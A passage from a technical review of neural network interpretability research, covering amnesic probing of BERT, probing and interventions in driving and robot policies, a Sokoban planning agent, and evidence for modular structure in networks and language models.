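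Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the correct labels back in a small extra vector and retraining the final step. Accuracy recovered to 97.3% for broad tags and 92.7% for detailed tags, but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so deleting those labels must have destroyed other information too. The check is lenient because adding the labels to undamaged activations also improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so part of any recovery comes from help that BERT did not originally have.

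*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with methods that alter the activations less. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation of words with that label and the average for all other words. For dependency labels, it removed 41 directions, compared with 779 in the paper's rerun of the original method. LEACE, a related method, is mathematically guaranteed to remove everything a linear probe could use. The table gives the share of visible words that BERT still predicted correctly, with the result of random deletion in brackets.

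| Method | Dependency labels | Detailed tags | Broad tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, rerun | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

In the rerun, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the three properties. With the gentler methods, random deletion did almost no harm, while targeted deletion still hurt performance every time. This is much better evidence that BERT uses these properties, or something closely tied to them. The gentler methods also change how important each property appears to be. With mean projection, deleting dependency labels lowers performance by about 15 points instead of 87, and deleting detailed tags does about twice as much harm as deleting dependency labels.

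### Judging an intervention by a probe or by the network's output

Researchers also have to choose what to measure after an intervention. Elazar and colleagues deleted information about broad tags from one layer, then trained new probes on the layers above. When the words were visible, deletion in any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for deletion in higher layers. Later layers can evidently rebuild much of what an early deletion removes, or extract it from a form that linear probes miss.

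Probing results describe how information passes through the network. Testing whether the network relies on that information requires checking its output, such as a word, a class label or a steering command. If removing a property from one layer leaves the output unchanged, the network may still rely on that property, because later layers may have rebuilt it before it was needed.

Another drawback of deletion is that it puts the network in a state no real sentence would produce. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) instead alters what the activations encode about relative clauses and measures the effect on verb agreement. This allows a more specific prediction than a drop in performance, because a given change should favour a particular form of the verb.

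### Reconstructing activations from linguistic features

Probe scores for different properties are hard to compare. In wav2vec 2.0, a probe can identify the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and phones with 70.3%, but this doesn't mean that the network devotes more of its activations to speakers. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their encoding probe starts with known features of the input and predicts the activations by linear regression. They measure the part it fails to predict:

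unexplained variance = squared prediction error / total variance of the activations

They then leave out one group of features and refit the regression. The rise in unexplained variance measures how much that group explains that the other groups don't.

In every layer of wav2vec 2.0, leaving phonetic or acoustic features out of the reconstruction raised the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker's identity. The contrast was greater after further training. In a version trained to identify speakers, the top layers encoded almost nothing but the speaker, although an ordinary probe could still read phones from them. In a version trained to transcribe speech, speaker identity added very little to the reconstruction of the top layers, even though an ordinary probe could still identify speakers from them.

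The method also helps separate correlated features, such as part of speech and word identity. In BERT, leaving out syntactic features increased the unexplained variance, though less than leaving out word vectors did. Word identity therefore can't account for everything that syntactic probes find. But some of what the syntactic features added may have little to do with grammar, because they included the word's position and the length of the sentence.

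Shen and colleagues stress that their method is observational. The network's answer could depend on a feature that accounts for little of the variance and not on one that accounts for a lot.

### Readable features that do not steer the output

A more demanding test is to push the activations along the direction that a probe reads and see whether the output follows. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, did this for six Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using copies saved at eight points in training. The tests were four families of short prompts built around contrasts between possible answers. For each model and saved copy, Xun trained a probe to predict the correct label, added its direction ŵ to the activation a at the same place,

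a ← a + λŵ

and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. Pushes of equal size in random directions showed how much change to expect by chance.

At the earliest saved copy, step 1,000 of 143,000, the probes already scored at least 0.99 in every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' own answers improved much later, and the largest model went from 0.52 to 0.91 only by the end of training. Pushing along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and saved copy. It made the answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps. It improved them in one, the largest model at step 8,000, but no longer did so at step 16,000.

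In most of these cases the representations never became causal, although the paper's subtitle says they become readable "before they become causal". About two of the 48 comparisons would cross Xun's threshold by chance, so the single helpful case may not be a real effect. Two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

These results don't show that the models ignored the information. A direction that is good for reading a property may be poor for changing it, and Xun intervened at only one place in each model. The smallest detectable effect was about eight times larger in the biggest model than in the smallest. The probes may have relied on some simple feature of the prompts, since they succeeded long before the models could answer.

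Two other studies suggest that the information probes can read overlaps only partly with the information that affects a model's output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared probes on the whole activation of Pythia models with probes restricted to the directions that most affect the output. As training went on, the unrestricted probes came to outperform the restricted ones in all five model sizes with usable data, although in two of them even the unrestricted probe ended no better than chance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to identify which features matter to a probe and which affect the model's answer. Deleting features in both groups changed the answer much more often than deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

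The size of the gap also depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) decoded relations between broader and narrower concepts in four models. Editing the corresponding directions gave a fair amount of control over the predicted words in two Llama models, but often little in Qwen3 14B.

Some apparent gaps come from the experiment itself. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3 models to find lines in Latin sermons that echo one another in form. Probes on the activations scored 0.93 out of 1, while the models' own answers scored 0.17 to 0.18. But a baseline that used only the distance between the lines scored 0.98, because parallel lines usually stand close together. The prompts listed the candidate lines in random order to hide this clue. The probes may therefore have succeeded by reading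 position, so their score is weak evidence about whether the models recognise the rhetoric.

### What would establish that a network uses a stage

Suppose researchers think a network works out in its middle layers whether a subject is singular or plural, and uses this to choose the verb. They would first need to show that this information is easier to extract from those layers than random labels are, and easier than it is to extract from an untrained copy of the network. They could then take the sentence "The senators behind the architect avoid spicy dishes" and change the subject from plural to singular in the activations, without changing the words. If the network uses this information, it should now prefer "avoids". Equally large changes in random directions should not have that effect, and predictions that don't depend on number should stay the same. Restoring the original value should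 make the network prefer "avoid" again.

The evidence that BERT uses broad part-of-speech tags already meets several of these conditions. Deleting the tags harms BERT's predictions more than random deletion does, even with the gentler methods, and restoring them undoes most of the harm. The errors are also the kind we would expect if BERT uses the tags. But Elazar and colleagues only removed the tags. The evidence would be stronger if changing a noun's tag to a verb's made BERT predict a verb.

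Researchers would also have to delete tags at different layers to show that a particular layer acts as the tagging stage. Deleting them just above that layer should do much more harm than deleting them just below it, because the layer would recompute tags deleted below it. When the words are visible, BERT comes fairly close to this pattern. It recovers tags well after early deletions, and a deletion at layer 11 does the most harm. When the words are hidden, the pattern reverses. Tags deleted from layer 2 never fully return, and probes on the layers above recover them only 33% to 42% of the time.

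## Whether networks trained to drive or move a robot represent lanes, objects and keypoints

Control is a harder test of rediscovery than recognition because the training signal is an action. Photograph classifiers are trained on the names of objects, and speech recognisers on spellings that roughly follow the sounds, but a driving network may be trained only on a steering angle or a path for each camera image. These don't identify lanes or other cars, so training favours representing them only if that helps the network choose the action.

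A driving network may find the right action without representing lanes or objects. Cars mostly keep doing what they have just been doing, so a car's recent motion predicts its next few seconds well. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which recent motion alone was enough to score highly on standard tests. Those tests were open-loop, meaning that they compared the network's proposed path with a recorded one. In a closed-loop test, the network's own actions determine what it meets next, so small mistakes can add up.

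### Road edges and saliency maps

ALVINN, an early driving network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989, had about 30 units between its input and output. Pomerleau found that what these units learned depended on the roads used in training. When every road had the same width, they responded to whole roads at particular positions in the image. When the width varied, some responded to a single road edge. Unlike the whole-road templates, the edge detectors resemble a stage of a classical lane finder, so ALVINN developed something like that stage only when the roads varied in width.

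NVIDIA's PilotNet applied the same approach to public roads with a convolutional network. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, paired each camera image with 1/r, where r is the radius of the human driver's turn. To find which parts of an image influenced the steering most, they made a saliency map:

1. In each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps (one per filter) into one map of how active each position is.
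2. Enlarge the top layer's map to the size of the map below it, and multiply the two position by position.
3. Repeat this down to the input image.

A region stays bright only if it is active at every layer. With three layers, activations of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 multiply to 0.50, while 0.8, 0.9 and 0.05 multiply to 0.04.

The maps highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars. On roads without markings, they highlighted parked cars or the grass at the edge. They did not highlight a crosswalk line nearly perpendicular to the direction of travel. They did highlight a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the researchers believed no such vehicle had appeared in the training data.

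To test whether these regions controlled the steering, Bojarski and colleagues widened them by 30 pixels and shifted them sideways in 200 images, leaving the background in place. The steering output changed in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

This is causal evidence about regions of the image, but it doesn't show that the network represents lanes or cars as categories. The network might respond to any strong line along the direction of travel, such as paint, a kerb or grass. The widened regions may also have covered much of the road, because early versions of PilotNet used images only about 65 pixels high.

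In mid-2019, the PilotNet group discovered that some versions of its network were steering by unintended distortions in the images. In their 2020 report, Bojarski and colleagues explain that their simulator warped recorded video to show what the camera would see if the car moved sideways. The warping assumed a flat world, so it distorted lampposts and other upright objects. Because the group had used the same warping to make training images, the network learned to infer from the distortions how far the view had shifted. Its simulator scores rose while its driving on real roads became less stable.

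The group measured the problem by recording one highway twice, with the human driver keeping close to the left edge of the lane and then to the right. A network that relied on the road should hold the same position in both simulations. A network that drifted half as far as the human each time scored 50%, and networks trained on human paths often scored higher. When the group replaced the human paths with lane centres that people had marked by hand, the scores fell below 5%. The hand-marked centres made the lane part of PilotNet's training signal, so finding lanes inside the later versions would not be evidence of rediscovery.

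### Predicting where other vehicles will go

A driving pipeline usually predicts the movements of other road users before it plans a path. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for this stage in three networks. One learned by copying recorded human driving, and another by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). The third, SMART, learned to predict the paths of many vehicles at once.

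None of these networks had to find objects, because their input describes the vehicles directly. The first two receive a list of up to 127 other vehicles, with properties such as speed and size, and road points already labelled as lanes, road edges or crosswalks. The study therefore tests for prediction and planning, but not for the earlier stages that find cars and lanes in an image.

The researchers divided the area around the car into an 8 × 8 grid, with cells 12.5 metres wide. They trained linear probes to name the cell that another vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. They trained the same kind of probe on the raw input and compared the two:

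gain = probe's score on the activations − probe's score on the raw input

The score was the average F1 over the cells, so rare positions counted as much as common ones. F1 combines the share of the probe's answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds.

In the network trained to copy human driving, predictions from activations were better than those from the raw input, and the gain grew with training data up to about 10,000 scenes. F1 stayed below 10%, though a high score is difficult with 64 equally weighted cells. The gains were larger for vehicles driving straight than for those turning or reversing. Later layers held less of this information than earlier ones, perhaps because they represented more of the car's own plan.

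More training data also concentrated the gain on vehicles that would be nearby a second later. But among those, the gain was not clearly larger for the ones coming closer, which matter most for safety.

Jeon and colleagues then examined episodes that ended in a collision. The probes on the copying network showed only a weak, scattered signal around the car four, three or two seconds beforehand. The signal became clearly concentrated near the car only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. The reinforcement-learning network showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that there was much less data. This analysis included only episodes that ended in a collision, so it leaves out any cases in which an early prediction helped the car avoid one.

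Another test removed all other vehicles from 10,000 scenes. Both networks then left the road more often, even though an empty road should be easier to drive. The researchers conclude that the networks partly depend on other vehicles for reasons unrelated to avoiding them, probably because most training scenes contained several.

To test whether planning uses the predictions, they changed a prediction inside the network. They took the probe's direction w for a chosen grid cell and added it to the other vehicle's activation g in an early layer:

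g′ = g + α × (average of w over the time horizons)

Here α sets the strength of the change. The rest of the network then ran as usual, and another probe read the car's own planned path from a later layer.

In some trials, the researchers moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the car's path, and in others they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. The planned path changed in 36 of 59 trials with the copying network, 37 of 58 with the reinforcement-learning network and 40 of 64 with SMART. In one example, a car was driving straight beside another vehicle, but its decoded plan curved away after the network mispredicted the other vehicle's path. Correcting the prediction moved the plan back towards a straight line.

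These results suggest that planning depends on prediction, as it does in a pipeline. But only 34 of the 181 trials corrected a mistake, and the researchers measured the plan with a probe, not by letting the car drive. The plan also sometimes stayed roughly right when the predictions were wrong.

### Sparse features in camera-based driving networks

Networks that drive from camera images need some way of finding objects, although an earlier network may provide it. The planner that Gagvani and colleagues studied receives images from one front-facing camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds and the route intent (left, right or straight on). It combines these inputs into a single vector, proposes 50 paths and selects the one with the best predicted score.

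The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on this vector and grouped features that tended to be active together. They found four groups: left turns, right turns, slow or stationary driving straight ahead, and fast driving straight ahead. By assigning each scene to its most active group, they recovered the route intent with 98.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns.

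The autoencoder had no labels for route intent, but the planner did not have to infer it. The designers fed it directly into the vector that the autoencoder analysed, along with the car's recent motion, including its speed. The four groups therefore mostly recover information that was already in the input.

To see what the camera contributed, the researchers ran 9,000 images through the planner with every combination of three route intents and two motion histories. They then divided the variation in the sparse features among the inputs:

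| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Route intent alone | 26.1% |
| Recent motion alone | 24.0% |
| Intent and motion in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Combinations that include the image | 18.5% |

The image clearly matters to the planner, but that isn't evidence that learning to drive produces visual stages, because the planner's visual features come from a pretrained vision transformer whose weights stayed frozen. An added training target for depth also encouraged the next layer to keep geometric information.

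The planner does use some of what the camera shows. When the researchers edited a green traffic light to red, the chosen path changed from driving forward to stopping. Linking this behaviour to individual features was harder. The researchers compared how each feature changed in response to such edits with how the planner's braking changed when they amplified that feature. The directions of the two changes matched in 61% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17.

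Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, found features closer to classical objects in a driving network called GTRS. Several responded to a car ahead and differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Another responded to yellow road markings at left turns. But GTRS learns to score each possible path separately on criteria such as collisions, lane keeping and obeying traffic lights. Its training signal therefore refers explicitly to lanes and lights, while PilotNet was trained on steering angles.

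The "car ahead" features affected all of these scores. Their influence on the collision scores was much stronger for paths likely to hit the vehicle in front, as it should be. One of these features also affected the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, since a vehicle close in front often means that traffic is waiting at a junction. A pipeline would normally check the light itself, so GTRS appears to have a recognisable object feature but use it partly as a shortcut.

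### Removing objects from the scene

Researchers can edit an image to see which objects affect a network's output, without locating those objects in the activations. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do They See?* for Alpamayo 1, a driving model that combines vision, language and action. They used an image generator to remove one object at a time from 210 street scenes and fill in a plausible background, then measured the average distance between the model's predicted paths before and after.

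Removing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Traffic lights had a large effect for their size. Where the researchers could identify the light's colour, removing a red light moved the path by 0.76 metres and a green one by 0.23.

The results for some scenes were much stranger. In one, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In others, a ball-shaped fixture beside the road was more influential than a person crossing it, or a pedestrian who had already crossed was more influential than one stepping into the car's path.

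These oddities may partly be noise. Across three runs of the model with different random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept the same rank, and about 40% of those in the top three stayed there. The model also received only a single still image from the front camera, with the other cameras blanked out. Class averages are therefore better evidence than any single scene. In 49.3% of cases, removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the one actually driven, which is about what random changes would produce.

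Removing one object at a time can also make each object seem less important than it is. If a person on the crosswalk and two red lights all mean "stop", the model may stop even without one of them. Panda and colleagues suggest that the model responds more to the scene as a whole than to separate objects. Their method cannot distinguish such a model from one that detects every object, several of which are reasons to stop.

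### Keypoints in a robot's vision

A classical robot first locates an object and then plans how to move its arm. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) describes a single network that does both. Between the network's visual and motor layers, an operation called spatial softmax turns each feature map into one point in the image.

Spatial softmax first converts a filter's responses a_ij at the different positions into positive weights that add up to 1:

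s_ij = exp(a_ij / α) / Σ exp(a_kl / α), with the sum over all positions

A smaller α concentrates the weight on the strongest responses. The network then calculates the average position, using these weights:

x = Σ s_ij × x_ij and y = Σ s_ij × y_ij

If the filter responds strongly in one place, the point is there. If it responds equally at columns 10 and 90 and hardly anywhere else, the point is at column 50, where there may be nothing of interest. A filter therefore gives a useful location most easily when it responds in only one place.

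These points are the only visual information that the motor layers receive. The designers had decided that one stage of the network would output a short list of image positions, so training could determine only what the points followed. That training began with visual layers whose weights came from a network trained to predict an object's pose, meaning its position and orientation.

Training on the task still changed the points considerably, with more of them on objects relevant to the task and fewer on the background. In a task with a bottle cap, the pose network's points were only along the bottle's right edge, while the final network's points were on both sides, including one on the cap. This is good evidence that training with actions can influence which parts of an object a network represents, but not that it creates a keypoint stage by itself.

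The policy succeeded in 88.9% of bottle-cap trials under training conditions and 62.5% in a test with visual changes, so the points may have been less reliable when the scene looked different.

### Object relations and movement in newer robot policies

Many newer robot policies are vision-language models that were later trained to produce actions, so any object representations found in them may predate the action training. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined one such policy, the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA, as it moved bowls in a simulator. They trained linear probes on its 33 sets of activations to read relations such as "the bowl is on the plate" and action states such as "the bowl has been grasped".

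Accuracy was above 0.90 at most layers and clearly lower at the first. The researchers had expected object relations to appear in earlier layers than action states, as they would in a pipeline, but found no such order.

The test was probably too easy to settle the question. In all ten tasks, the robot picked up one of two bowls and put it on the plate. The objects were the same in every task, and only the two bowls' starting positions changed. The researchers dropped labels that were true less than 1% or more than 99% of the time, but did not balance the rest. For a relation that holds 5% of the time, a probe that always answers "no" would score 0.95. Lu and colleagues say that the lack of variety could have hidden a difference between layers.

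Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, went further by changing activations and measuring the robot's movement. Part of each layer computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with one neuron setting the weight of each vector. The researchers interpreted each vector by the words or coded actions it made more likely. They chose neurons whose vectors favoured words related to "fast" or "slow" and held those neurons' activations at a fixed value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm.

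Activating the "fast" neurons produced movements about 28% larger on average than activating the "slow" ones, although the effect varied widely between settings. Activating neurons related to "up" had little effect when limited to early layers, and much more in late ones. But vectors that favoured coded actions were present in every layer, so the network didn't divide cleanly into earlier layers for understanding the task and later layers for controlling the arm.

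These concepts affect what the robot does, but they mostly come from earlier training on images and text. Häon and colleagues studied a second policy, π0, and found meaningful patterns in its vectors about as often as in the vision-language model it came from. Action training seems to have connected existing concepts to movements.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what action training can add. It trained linear probes to estimate the fraction of a task remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. On successful runs, probes on the robot policy π0.5 explained 83% of the variance, compared with 69% for probes on PaliGemma, the vision-language model π0.5 is built on.

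Some of this difference may come from π0.5's training on 5,000 demonstrations from the same simulator. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested a model that judges progress from robot videos. It reached only 76% even after further training on videos from these tasks, though that training used far fewer examples. Learning to act may therefore have made the stage of the task easier to read, which would be useful for choosing the next movement.

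### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The networks above had help from object lists, pretrained vision or training targets that referred to the old stages. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had less help with planning. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The agent learned from rewards alone, with no built-in search procedure or model of how moves change the board.

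Linear probes could nevertheless read a plan from its activations. For each square, the probes predicted which direction the agent would next step onto it from and which way the agent would push a box off it. When Bush and colleagues changed the activations to represent a different plan, the agent's behaviour changed too. Jeon and colleagues based their intervention on this study, but they measured its effect on a decoded plan, whereas Bush and colleagues also measured the agent's behaviour.

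The agent's design still made planning easier. Its network repeats its calculation several times before each move, and its activations form a grid that matches the board. The agent learned during training how to use both features for planning, but the features themselves were built in.

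## Whether the stages form separate modules inside the network

Bush and colleagues could read and edit the Sokoban agent's plan, but this doesn't show that a separate part of the network does the planning. Each stage of a pipeline is a separate component, so engineers could take the character recogniser out of an old cheque reader, test it alone and replace it with a better one. If a network has fully rediscovered a stage, researchers should be able to do the same with the part of the network that performs it.

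Researchers look for two kinds of separation. Structural modularity means that neurons form groups with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. Functional modularity means that removing a group of neurons impairs one function but not the others. A network can have one without the other, since a tightly connected group may serve several functions, and the neurons that serve one function may be scattered across the network.

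### Clusters in the weights

To measure structural modularity, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each network as a web of neurons joined by links, where a link is as strong as the absolute size of its weight. A standard algorithm divided the neurons into groups X_i, and the researchers scored the division by its normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i), over all groups i

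W is the total strength of the links that leave the group. The volume, vol, is the total strength of the links at each neuron, summed over the group, so links inside the group count twice. Suppose two groups each have internal links of total strength 9, and links of total strength 2 join them. Each volume is 2 × 9 + 2 = 20, and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If each group's internal links had total strength 5 and the links between groups had total strength 10, the n-cut would be 1. A lower n-cut means the groups are more separate.

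A network might score low only because a few of its weights are large, so the researchers also scored copies with the weights in each layer shuffled. Large networks trained on ImageNet were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks depended on the training method. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, gives figures for small networks with 90% of their weights pruned, each divided into four groups of neurons. Some were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

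| Training images | Dropout | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

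The n-cut divided by four is the average share of a group's link strength that leads outside the group. Even the lowest n-cut in the table, 1.73, gives a share of about 43%, and the paper calls the networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

The clusters may partly reflect a division of labour. Filan and colleagues trained some networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side. These networks could process the two halves of the image separately, and they were more clusterable, relative to their shuffles, than networks trained on images whose two halves always showed the same digit. But in the earlier study, networks that had memorised arbitrary labels for images of random noise were also more clusterable than all their shuffles. Random noise has no edges or parts to detect, so clusters alone are poor evidence of stages.

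Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters have functions. They compared each cluster with 19 random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer. An unusually large number of clusters were important, meaning removing them hurt performance, but the average cluster was not always more important than a random group. Neurons within a cluster tended to respond to similar input features, though not to the same class of object.

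### Finding modules with weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, identified modules by their function rather than by clustering. They trained a network on a whole task and froze its weights. Then they trained a mask, a set of on–off switches for the weights, on only one part of the task, with a penalty for every weight left on. The weights that stayed on form the module for that part. Inverting the mask removes the module and shows what the rest of the network can still do.

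One network had to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. It used partly separate weights for the two, especially in its hidden layers. Two other networks, one simple layered and one recurrent, had to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d. Removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20% in the layered network and to 2% in the recurrent one. Accuracy on the second sum stayed at 94% and 100%, respectively.

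By the removal test, the two groups of weights are excellent modules, but both do addition. The networks had learned it twice, where a programmer would write one adder and use it for both sums. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, and ordinary weights change the data as they move it.

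The researchers found a similar lack of reuse in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They first trained a network on every kind of command, then learned a mask from examples in which "jump" was never combined with other words, though other verbs were. In a recurrent network, the mask removed almost half of the final-layer weights for "JUMP", and the remaining network did poorly on the missing combinations. A network with one general rule for "twice" shouldn't need extra weights for "jump twice".

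### Subroutines within one task

*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) looked for steps within a single task, like the stages of a pipeline. Networks were given four images and had to pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape was inside another and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could compute "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could learn a single template for the combination.

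The researchers learned a mask for one check, such as "inside", and tested the resulting subnetwork on cases that depended on each check. They then removed that subnetwork from the full network and repeated the tests. If the checks are separate, the subnetwork should do better on "inside" cases than on "touching" cases, and the network without it should do better on "touching" cases. They ran similar tests on a four-layer BERT, using sentences whose subject and verb both had to be singular.

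Most results, though not all, were consistent with the networks having a separate module for each check. In ResNet-50 networks that had to check both contact and the number of shapes, the contact check had its own small module, while the number check was more spread out. Three of the ResNet-50 results were no different from those for a network with random weights, so mask training can produce apparent modules by itself. Starting from pretrained weights made the modules more consistent in BERT but didn't help in the vision networks.

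This is some of the best evidence that ordinary training can produce separable subroutines. However, neither check uses the other's result, whereas a parser in a pipeline depends on the tagger's output. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that training can produce a chain of subroutines.

### Specialised neurons in language models

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, divided the neurons of T5, a Google language model, into groups without changing the model, then looked for groups with unusually many neurons that predicted word senses, facts or the answers to language tasks. For facts, 21.4% of the groups qualified, compared with 6.1% of random groups. The groups' functions largely settled after about 15% of training, while those of single neurons took about 75%.

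Adding noise to about 3% of the groups lowered average accuracy on language tasks by nearly 30 points, to the level of guessing. The researchers had chosen those groups using four tasks, but the noise also severely hurt performance on five others. The model clearly depends on these groups, but this doesn't show that each serves a single function.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested selectivity more directly in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains, and paired each problem with a slightly different one, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they picked the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. The researchers then replaced the chosen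 neurons' activations with those from the paired problem:

| Domain of the neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The four kinds of neurons were mostly in the same middle and late layers, though language neurons were also common in early ones. Han and colleagues suggest that the models first parse the input and then reason about it, which resembles a pipeline with two very broad stages. But the "language" category combines grammar, word formation and word meaning, so the result can't show whether tagging and parsing use separate parts of the network.

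The evidence for finer divisions is more mixed. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, traced circuits for ten tasks in five models. Circuits for grammar and other aspects of linguistic form overlapped little with circuits for reasoning and factual knowledge, but they also overlapped little with one another. Even so, a circuit for one formal task performed the other formal tasks better than it performed reasoning or knowledge tasks. The models may therefore do similar grammatical work in several places, much as Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice.

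In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) found a sharp difference between subjects and languages in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A linear probe could identify, with more than 85% accuracy, which of four school and university subject areas a question came from. But none of the models' 939,008 neurons had more than 60% of its activity in one area, and removing the neurons most associated with an area also harmed performance in the others.

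English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code did have specialised neurons. Removing the 2% of neurons most associated with Chinese from Mistral-7B raised its loss on Chinese text by 8.58 more than removing random neurons did, so the probability it gave to the correct next piece of text typically fell by a further factor of about 5,000. On English text, the extra loss was only 0.013. Armstrong and colleagues argue that specialised neurons form when parts of the training text have distinct vocabularies, as different languages do but school subjects don't.

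Han and colleagues' results count against that as a general rule, because their reasoning domains were all in English or simple notation. The two groups also chose neurons differently. Armstrong and colleagues looked for neurons that were more active in one domain, a method they acknowledge can miss neurons that affect the answer. Their models were much smaller too, so model size may explain part of the disagreement.

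### Shared neurons and direct connections

Functions are harder to separate when their features share neurons. Suppose one task uses the sum of two neurons' activations and another uses their difference. For activations of 5 and 3, the sum is 8 and the difference is 2. Setting the first neuron to zero changes these to 3 and −3, which harms both tasks. Changing the activations to 1 and −1 instead reduces the sum to zero and leaves the difference at 2, so the functions are separate even though both use the same two neurons.

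In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small recurrent networks on several tasks to look for separation that single neurons don't reveal. They scored how cleanly they could remove a network's ability to do one task without harming its ability to do another. In one type of network, removing chosen neurons gave a score of 0.00, while removing learned combinations of neurons gave scores up to 0.47.

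Saha and colleagues looked for separate sets of directions for grammar and meaning in language models. They tested whether each set could find sentences with similar grammar or similar meaning, using a score of 0 if both sets did equally well and 1 if only the right set succeeded. In one model, sets made of whole neurons scored 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning, while the most flexible combinations scored 0.94 and 0.66. The separation held throughout the network's depth, which fits parallel processing better than successive stages. They did not remove these directions and check the models' output, so for language this is evidence about how information is arranged, not about function.

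Direct connections between layers are another obstacle to forming separate modules. In most transformers, each component can use the output of every earlier one, whereas a pipeline's parser may receive only the tagger's output. These connections help explain why the models Lad and colleagues tested kept most of their accuracy after losing a middle layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites earlier work in which image networks kept working after losing a layer only if they had such connections.

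Removing one part of a network can also change how other parts behave. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another had a larger effect and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation after the removal of individual attention heads, which make up these layers, but it was imperfect and noisy.

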